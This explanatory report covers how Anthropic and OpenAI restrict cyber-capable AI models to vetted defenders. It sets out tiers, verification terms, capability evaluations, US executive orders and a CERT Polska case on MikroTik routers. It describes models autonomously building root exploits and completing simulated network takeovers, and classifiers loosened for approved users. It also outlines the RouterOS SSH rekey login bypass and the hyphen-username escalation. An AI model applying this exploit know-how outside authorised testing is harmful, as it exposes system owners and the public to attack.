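# Who should count as a trusted defender for restricted cyber-capable AI models

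## What is a restricted cyber model, and why is access to it limited?

A restricted cyber model is an AI model whose full ability to find or exploit software flaws is available only to users its developer has approved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since built several, most recently GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. Both companies run trusted-access schemes, which give verified users either a model the public cannot use or fewer blocks on a model than the public gets. People and organisations that receive this access in order to protect systems are called trusted defenders, but there is disagreement about who should qualify. A national cyber agency, a water company, a bank and a volunteer who maintains a file-compression library all have software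 to protect. Each approval also adds an account that an attacker might steal, buy or gain access to by deception.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) explains why the company limited access to Mythos Preview. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many of these flaws had survived because few people had the skill to find them. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected the same capability to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely, so it wanted to give the owners of important software a temporary head start in finding flaws.

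### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do this, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

Max Justicz, chief technology officer of a robotics startup, hunts for vulnerabilities as a hobby. He had once found one in software that runs on Ubuntu, a widely used operating system based on Linux. In 2026 he asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for bugs in the same code that were at least as serious. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that within two hours the model found a convoluted flaw that could let an attacker take control of Ubuntu servers.

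After finding a suspicious line of code, a researcher still has to show that the flaw is real and does damage. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran an automated system against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the system produced 2,308 suspected bugs in 12 hours, far too many for people to check by hand. AI agents then tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. The researchers wrote that finding bugs was the easy part, and that they struggled to establish which ones they could reproduce, which security boundary each one crossed, and which ones the maintainers needed to see first.

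Defenders write exploits because a working one largely answers those questions, but it still needs checking. In an early run, the agents reported 200 exploits that gained root (full administrative control of a machine), and human reviewers found that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned.

Up to this point, a defender and a criminal read the same code, ask a model the same questions and end up with the same exploit. Security people call this dual-use work. It is the main reason access is hard to limit to defenders, because a developer who looks only at the requests often cannot tell whether they come from a defender or a criminal.

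They differ in whom they tell about a flaw. Justicz told the Debian Project, the open-source group that maintains the affected software. Finders usually report such flaws privately, because anyone who learns of one before a patch exists can use it. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of its own unpatched findings. The hash is a kind of fingerprint that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the flaws now.

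Debian issued a patch, and Fernholz knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. But the patch doesn't protect a server until its operator installs it. The delay is dangerous because patches to open-source code are public, and a careful reader can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. OpenAI's researchers expect that even less capable models may be able to write exploits once the flaws are public. They also warned that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary user account on a machine without the latest patches should be assumed to have root access already.

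### Two ways to hold a capability back

The blunt way to limit access is to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Withholding the model to prevent attacks also keeps the public from using it for legitimate work. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and at its launch Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores of any model on various programming tests.

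The other method is to release the model with a safety classifier, a separate system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and then to loosen the classifier for approved users. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its 21 August post, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), explains that Fable 5 made the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Mythos 5 is the version for approved organisations, which need to do that work. A programmer can use Fable 5 to write an online shop, but not to prove that a flaw in the shop's database is exploitable, even if the programmer owns the database. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company released the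 model broadly without making all its cyber capabilities equally accessible.

Classifiers block some legitimate security work. Anthropic acknowledged this in April, when it promised a verification programme for security professionals its blocks would affect.

Loosening the classifier does not always give users access to the capability, because the model itself can also refuse a request. OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol with the system-level cyber guardrails removed, and adds that the model can still refuse some highly dual-use requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's August 2026 tests on advanced work, such as chaining exploits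 together or getting round a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests and the Blue version to 2%, which suggests that the model still refused nearly all of the hardest requests under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and reserved for Red, responded to 95%.

Blue has some use, since Justicz found his flaw with it. But two people with "trusted access" can have very different tools, so it matters which tools an applicant is requesting.

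### How strong these models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

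A month later the figure had doubled. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation is built around industrial equipment, and no model had solved it before. AISI noted that a notable jump in capability does not always come with a new release. This complicates trusted access, because an organisation approved for a named model in April might have had access to a considerably stronger version by May.

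In the same May report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in 7 of 10.

These tests were easier than a real attack. AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network and told them to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not tell how it would fare against well-defended ones. A later outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests a similar limit. It judges that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

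GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI released it to a small group of Red customers on 5 November 2026. The company rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous capabilities. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had the lower rating of High.

The most widely reported number was 948, from the October run on the Linux kernel. It counts the distinct vulnerabilities that the system exploited, according to the breakdown that Help Net Security took from OpenAI's research post. Of 2,308 suspected bugs, the agents reproduced 1,724 and used those to build 1,169 working root exploits. OpenAI then grouped the exploits that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 vulnerabilities. The press disagreed about what the number counts, and Fernholz understated it by writing of 948 "potential issues", a description that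 fits the 2,308 suspected bugs.

Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. All 948 require the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine, so none is enough on its own to break in from the internet. Most recorded Linux flaws are low priority or in obsolete drivers, as TechSpot notes, but each of these gave full control of a standard desktop system with its usual protections switched on. OpenAI had exploited 166 flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The run that exploited 948 cost about $1.2 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Prize competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this type.

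The maintainers had not fixed all the flaws either. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats a claim that every flaw OpenAI announced that week had been reported and patched. Help Net Security's figures contradict that claim. When the ten days of scanning and analysis ended, 61 of the 948 had patches in the main kernel, and OpenAI was still sending out reports in November.

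The Firefox result is smaller but better confirmed. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified them as high severity. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) said that his team had hardened the code with several generations of advanced models before these vulnerabilities were found.

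GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw in a remote target when told which flaw to use. Its predecessor scored 32.1%. GPT-6 Cyber still failed more than half the time, even though it didn't have to find the flaws itself. OpenAI ran this test and the Linux work and assigned the Critical rating, and outsiders have checked little of this so far. OpenAI also sells access to the model, which gives it some incentive to report alarming results. Even so, the Firefox flaws and the kernel patches are real, and AISI, which has no product to sell, found the same trend in the spring.

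### Who is asking for access

The groups that want these models control different parts of the path from flaw to installed patch.

Open-source maintainers look after publicly available code and decide which changes to accept. Many are volunteers or small nonprofit foundations. They can accept a patch to software that millions of machines depend on, but they cannot make anyone install the patch.

A software-as-a-service (SaaS) provider runs software, such as a payroll system or a shared document editor, online for many customers. It controls both the code and the servers, so a single fix can protect all its customers on the same day. Ordinary enterprises, which use software to run some other business, can fix the code they wrote themselves, but they must wait for vendors to patch the software they bought and then install those patches.

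Operators of critical infrastructure run systems such as power, water, health care and payments, whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or the state. They face much the same difficulty as enterprises, but the consequences are worse and the equipment is more unusual. In November the industrial security firm Dragos described a test in a mock power plant where an OpenAI model found two unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. A utility that runs such software can shield it or switch it off, but normally only the vendor can repair it.

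Government agencies defend their own networks and often supervise infrastructure operators. Some also break into other people's systems as part of their job, which makes it less clear whether they count as defenders.

Security firms mostly work on systems they don't own. Clients hire them to watch networks, respond to break-ins or act as a red team, a group with permission to attack a system to test its defences. They also provide skills that other groups lack. For example, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI that pairs the firm's engineers with more than 30 open-source projects. Independent researchers aren't responsible for clients or for systems of their own. They find flaws in other people's software for money, reputation or fun, and depend on the maintainer to act on their reports.

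The groups overlap. JPMorganChase is both an enterprise and part of the payment system. Microsoft writes an operating system, runs online services on it and sells security products to protect both. Fixing the flaw in the Ubuntu software also took several groups. A hobbyist found it, Debian's maintainers patched it, and the people running the servers then had to install the patch.

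## Who can get access now, and on what terms?

By early December 2026, a hobbyist, an open-source maintainer and a company running servers could all apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for trusted access, though not all for the same kind. Anthropic began in April by giving access to a few dozen organisations it had chosen, and six months later it let outside applicants in general request its strongest models. OpenAI began in February with a scheme for verifying users, then required further approvals for its most capable cyber models.

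### Project Glasswing, April to October

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners. Nine are technology or security companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so none of the eleven is a utility, a hospital or a government agency. About 40 other organisations also had access, for a total of about 50.

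Partners could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search for flaws, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests (simulated break-ins). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes. Maintainers of open-source software could get access separately through the Claude for Open Source programme.

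On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the newcomers are based in more than 15 countries and work in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

The closest thing Glasswing had to a published entry test, given in the same post, is whether a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours organisations whose code many others rely on. A company that writes software for thousands of hospitals would pass it more easily than any one hospital, and many of the June partners were vendors of this kind.

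NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, may also have received access at this point. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they did, but Anthropic's post doesn't mention either.

Professionals outside Glasswing had a lesser option, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Its first version loosened the safety classifiers on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, but did not include Mythos, the model that had caused the alarm. So for about half a year a security team could pass Anthropic's checks and still have no access to Mythos. In June Anthropic said it meant to offer Mythos-level capability through the programme, because hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it. In August Anthropic let business customers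 run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product, which gave them the model's findings but not open-ended use of it.

### The Cyber Verification Program since 6 October

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) merged the two schemes into one with three tiers. Every tier includes the same models, which were at first Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with Mythos 5.2 added by 2 December. The tiers differ in how much the classifiers block.

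Many programmers don't need to apply. Anthropic still lets everyone use its public models to review code, fix known problems, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The programme is for people whose work the classifiers interrupt, such as those who take malware apart or need to prove that an exploit works.

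The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December. In the table, multi-factor authentication means a login that requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It is phishing-resistant when a fake login page cannot capture and reuse that proof, as with a physical security key. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the model without anyone logging in.

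| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming; development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only: testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations only: teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
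| **Approved users** | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Evidence** | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of the team's skill and standing; in-house and government teams also confirm that someone with authority approves each test | Identity and work details, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
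| **Security controls** | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day keys, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Anthropic tested how much the tiers matter by giving Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It ran each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no approval. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and four attempts succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and 34 attempts succeeded.

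These are Anthropic's own figures. The benchmark is closer to an attack than to the malware analysis or incident response that Defense Access is for, so a Defense user may find the model more helpful in daily work than four successes in 50 would suggest. But the figures do show the main barrier, which is that someone with Defense Access has the same model as a professional red team but can seldom get it to run a whole operation.

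Even Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Anthropic also bans some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), extortion and election interference.

**Individuals.** An independent researcher, a volunteer maintainer or a bug bounty hunter (someone who finds flaws for rewards from companies) can get Defense Access and nothing higher. The applicant must describe the work and have a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone that can take a live selfie. In October, both Help Net Security and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* described the eligible researchers as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. In its December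 terms, Anthropic does not list such a record among the things an individual must prepare, but it advises applicants who cite a bug bounty profile to make sure it is public.

Approved users still have to pay for Mythos. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, they can use it only with usage credits bought separately. On the more expensive Max and Ultra plans, subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and the public Fable models combined before they need credits.

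**Critical infrastructure.** Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and it reserves Specialized Access for teams that red-team systemically important infrastructure. A power company that wants to investigate suspicious activity on its network would apply for Defense Access, just as a payroll provider would. If the company has its own red team, it can apply for Red Team Access and use its listing in a sector registry as part of the evidence. To get Specialized Access, the team would have to show that it has authority to test systemically important infrastructure and name the tasks that Red Team Access still blocks. Anthropic reviews each of these applications together with the US government.

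Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the models they were already using. As a result, some organisations have top-tier access because Anthropic chose them in April or June for how widely their code is used, while a newcomer with equally important code must show that it tests high-risk systems.

The evidence a red team must provide depends on the kind of applicant. A company with an in-house red team must document its security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its lead, and show competence through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A government team must provide the same evidence, except for the documents about its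 security programme.

An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence, such as an accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and recent proof of client work. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

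**Limits on users.** An approved company can give the higher tiers only to people on the team named in its application. In Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, every administrator takes up one of the 75 or 25 places. If the company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The rules for Defense Access are much looser. Anthropic suggests giving it to the rest of the security team and to developers whose work touches on security, and on a Team plan it automatically covers everyone in the organisation.

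From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop allowing long-lived API keys. Anthropic advises customers to move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity with short-lived credentials issued by a system the organisation already trusts. The two higher tiers have required phishing-resistant logins from the start. The published terms for those tiers are slightly inconsistent about keys. Applicants must attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the set-up instructions for Claude Console tell them to turn keys off.

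**Data.** Anthropic keeps records of what participants do with the models so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without having these records kept. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an arrangement under which eligible companies would store the data in cloud systems they control.

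An approval covers an organisation's work on its own code, products and infrastructure. In every tier, it also covers bug bounty research and independent research that finds flaws and reports them privately. Security work for clients needs a separate approval. A water company therefore cannot lend its access to outside testers it hires. The testing firm has to apply in its own name, first for a tier and then for permission to work for clients.

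The 24 October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed factors that might lead the company to turn an organisation down, including the legal environment the organisation operates in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme predates Glasswing by two months. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, announced a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable model for cyber work. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to watch for suspicious activity, but it expected both safeguards to hinder some honest security work. The pilot was meant to reduce this problem for users who had established their identity and good faith. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could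 ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). The name at first covered a combination of OpenAI's models, Trusted Access for Cyber, a code-scanning tool called Codex Security and a network of partners, as the company described it in June. Access to its specialised models remained limited. CyberMaterial reported that month that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had gone to only about 30 companies in the partner programme.

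OpenAI's present tiers date from 10 August, when *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red for vulnerability research, exploit development and security testing. The post also announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red and described both tiers as available to approved individuals as well as organisations.

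By 21 November that was no longer so. OpenAI now takes applications for Red only from businesses and other organisations. A few individuals may hold it as an exception, but no one can apply for it as an individual. These were the terms on that date:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, building detection tools, ranking vulnerabilities, checking patches | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
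| **Who may apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| **General models with fewer refusals** | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **Specialised cyber models** | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that already had it |

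The row on general models matters most to anyone with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has loosened safeguards for Blue users only on its older or less capable models, so a Blue user who opens GPT-6 Astra gets the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser safeguards but has not given a date. The effect showed in November, when OpenAI ran RemoteExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws remotely. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and that Astra under Blue refused all of them.

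An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery by email. Users must register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one physical security key. Users who lose their sign-in methods and their recovery keys may lose the account permanently. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

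**Organisations.** OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. It then weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Red requires "stronger verification", but OpenAI's help page doesn't list the documents that would satisfy it. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form as of 28 November, first asks whether the applicant is a government body or is applying to support a government's work, but doesn't explain how answering yes affects the application.

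**GPT-6 Cyber.** This model came out in November. An organisation that has Red still needs separate approval to use it, and OpenAI first checks the organisation's security set-up. Programs can call the model only from approved internet addresses. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the small first group of customers to concern that the model could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI named Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the security firm Calif among those already using it, and said it would widen access over time. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, but researchers still need permission to test the target.

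### Where the terms agree and where they part

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify applicants' identities, monitor use and forbid work on systems the user has no permission to test. Both also exclude individuals from the tiers meant for penetration testing. After approval, an administrator usually has to turn on access for particular people or projects, although Anthropic turns it on automatically for individuals and small teams. Neither company lets an approved organisation pass its access on to customers, but both have a separate route for firms that want to serve clients. OpenAI's is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

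For a small applicant, the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is which model comes with the lower tier. Anthropic gives a verified volunteer the same Mythos model as a bank's red team and relies on classifiers to block the most dangerous uses. OpenAI doesn't give the volunteer its specialised models, and it keeps the public safeguards on its newest general ones. If Anthropic's classifiers have a gap, more people could find it, while OpenAI's Blue users work with models at least a step behind the best.

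The terms also differ for independent researchers, who mostly study software that belongs to someone else. Anthropic expressly allows bug bounty work and private reporting of flaws under its ordinary terms. OpenAI lets users test or analyse only what they own, operate or have explicit permission to examine. A bug bounty normally gives that permission. The rule is less clear for researchers who look for flaws in an open-source program on their own computers, because they own the machine but not the code.

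Anthropic also publishes more of its conditions than OpenAI does. A testing firm can read in advance which accreditations Anthropic accepts and how many staff it may enrol, while OpenAI describes the factors it weighs but keeps more discretion. OpenAI tightened its login rules first, at least for individuals, who have needed a physical key since the autumn. Anthropic's comparable rule for its lowest tier takes effect on 15 December and accepts any phishing-resistant method.

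The US government has a formal role in only one of the two published procedures. It helps Anthropic review every new applicant for Specialized Access, including those from abroad. OpenAI said in June that it was in ongoing talks with the government about its models' capabilities and future releases, but its published terms for Daybreak give officials no role in choosing who gets access.

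## Why put governments and critical infrastructure first?

An attacker might steal any approved account, and a developer runs roughly the same risk whether the account belongs to a shoe retailer or a water company. The benefits of approval differ far more, because a break-in at the retailer may cost customers money and expose their personal data, while a shutdown at a hospital or water plant can kill people. A developer that can approve only a limited number of users should therefore start with those whose failure would harm the public most.

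Infrastructure operators also need more time than most organisations to fix flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes many of them as short of staff and money while they defend complex, ageing systems. Operators can't restart the equipment in a pumping station every time a patch comes out, so those who learn of a flaw on the same day as the attackers may stay exposed for a long time. The head start from restricted access is temporary. NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber agency, considered it almost certain (90 to 100% probability) that competition would soon lead some company to release such a model commercially to everyone. If the head start is short, the organisations that take longest to make repairs have the strongest claim to an early warning.

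Public bodies are also easier to hold to account. An agency has a legal mandate and officials whom a court or parliament can question. A hobbyist may be just as honest, but an AI developer has less evidence by which to judge that.

A small group is also easier to check and monitor. Anthropic could apply its security requirements to every organisation that joined Glasswing in June. But Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that month that the company could never manually enrol every organisation that needed the model.

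### What the US government ordered

President Trump signed two documents on the subject in the first week of June 2026. The first, which covers infrastructure, was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June. In it, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators to get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these tools would include "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in classified tests. His examples of operators were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

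The order also puts the federal government first. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

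A utility would be one of the other trusted partners, so it would benefit from the government's 30-day head start only if officials share what they find. Trump ordered a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would confirm flaws and coordinate patches, but the order doesn't require agencies to share the flaws they discover during the head start.

The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), was signed on 5 June and covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Trump directed them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until early October, to change their procurement so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.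 He also made commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use lawful, and prohibited unlawful surveillance.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum covers all kinds of AI, including autonomous weapons, but never mentions critical infrastructure. So it is good evidence that the US government wants the best models for its own staff, but it doesn't entitle a water company to anything.

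### Which agencies and operators have access

Anthropic didn't name the infrastructure organisations that joined Glasswing in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the new group included organisations in countries friendly to the United States, such as France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Cybersecurity Dive reported as fact that Anthropic had also admitted the EU agency ENISA.

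OpenAI made its largest offer to infrastructure operators on 3 September. Daybreak for Frontline Defenders is a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical help, beginning in the United States. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, had signed an open letter calling for wider access to AI tools for defenders. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted AI developers to offer models and practical support, especially to critical infrastructure.

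OpenAI gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electricity grids, state and local governments, and community and regional banks. It also prioritizes nonprofits and open-source maintainers, so it is selecting applicants for lack of money as well as for sector.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, not cash, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months, or by early March 2027. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what a utility would pay after that.

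Money alone would not help an operator that has nobody to run the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support. It therefore began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat intelligence with thousands of American public bodies. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders Daybreak access and guided training. OpenAI has also been meeting utilities directly. The second meeting included companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and these companies together serve more than half the US population.

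In Europe, OpenAI has given its cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure under persistent attack. NATO also has access, as *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported in mid-November. The alliance's Communications and Information Agency handles the access, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month.

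The NATO figure measures how much text went through the models, not whether the alliance's networks became safer. There is better evidence from ENISA, which used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run. All four now have published fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for those institutions, have since published a joint study of 27 software projects.

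### CERT Polska and the MikroTik routers

CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, has published a detailed account of how it used these models to study RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Network World's *MikroTik patches flaws currently being exploited to take over routers* lists telecommunications, education and government among the sectors that use these routers.

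The team had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme for government agencies, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026). The team's researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. They reported vulnerabilities privately to MikroTik, which released patches on 3 September.

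Two days later, CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) announced six vulnerabilities. An attacker who combined two of them could take full control of a router without a password if the router accepted logins from the internet over SSH, a standard protocol for administering machines remotely. Criminals or spies were already doing this. On the day of the announcement, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed machines, counted at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open, though it didn't check how many had the flaws.

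A later analysis, CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026), explains how the attack worked. SSH lets either side ask for new encryption keys at any time. If an attacker asked partway through logging in, RouterOS skipped the remaining steps and opened a session as if the login had succeeded. That session had no privileges, but the attacker got full administrative rights by using a username that began with a hyphen, which changed how the router's login program interpreted its instructions.

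OpenAI says its models helped CERT Polska identify six vulnerabilities, which MikroTik then fixed. But according to the analysis, attacks had been under way since at least 2 September, the day before the patches. CERT Polska had not reported the username flaw, though MikroTik's patch already blocked it. The team found that flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version and reading logs that worried administrators had posted online. It identified the flaw within an hour of combining the two. So a skilled government team with restricted models found several serious vulnerabilities, but attackers were the first to use the most important combination of flaws.

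The case still shows what a national agency can add to a model. CERT Polska received information about the attacks through internal channels, assigned the new flaw its official identifier, gave MikroTik a working demonstration, and told administrators which traces to look for. An independent researcher could do some of this but would rarely have the same information about live attacks.

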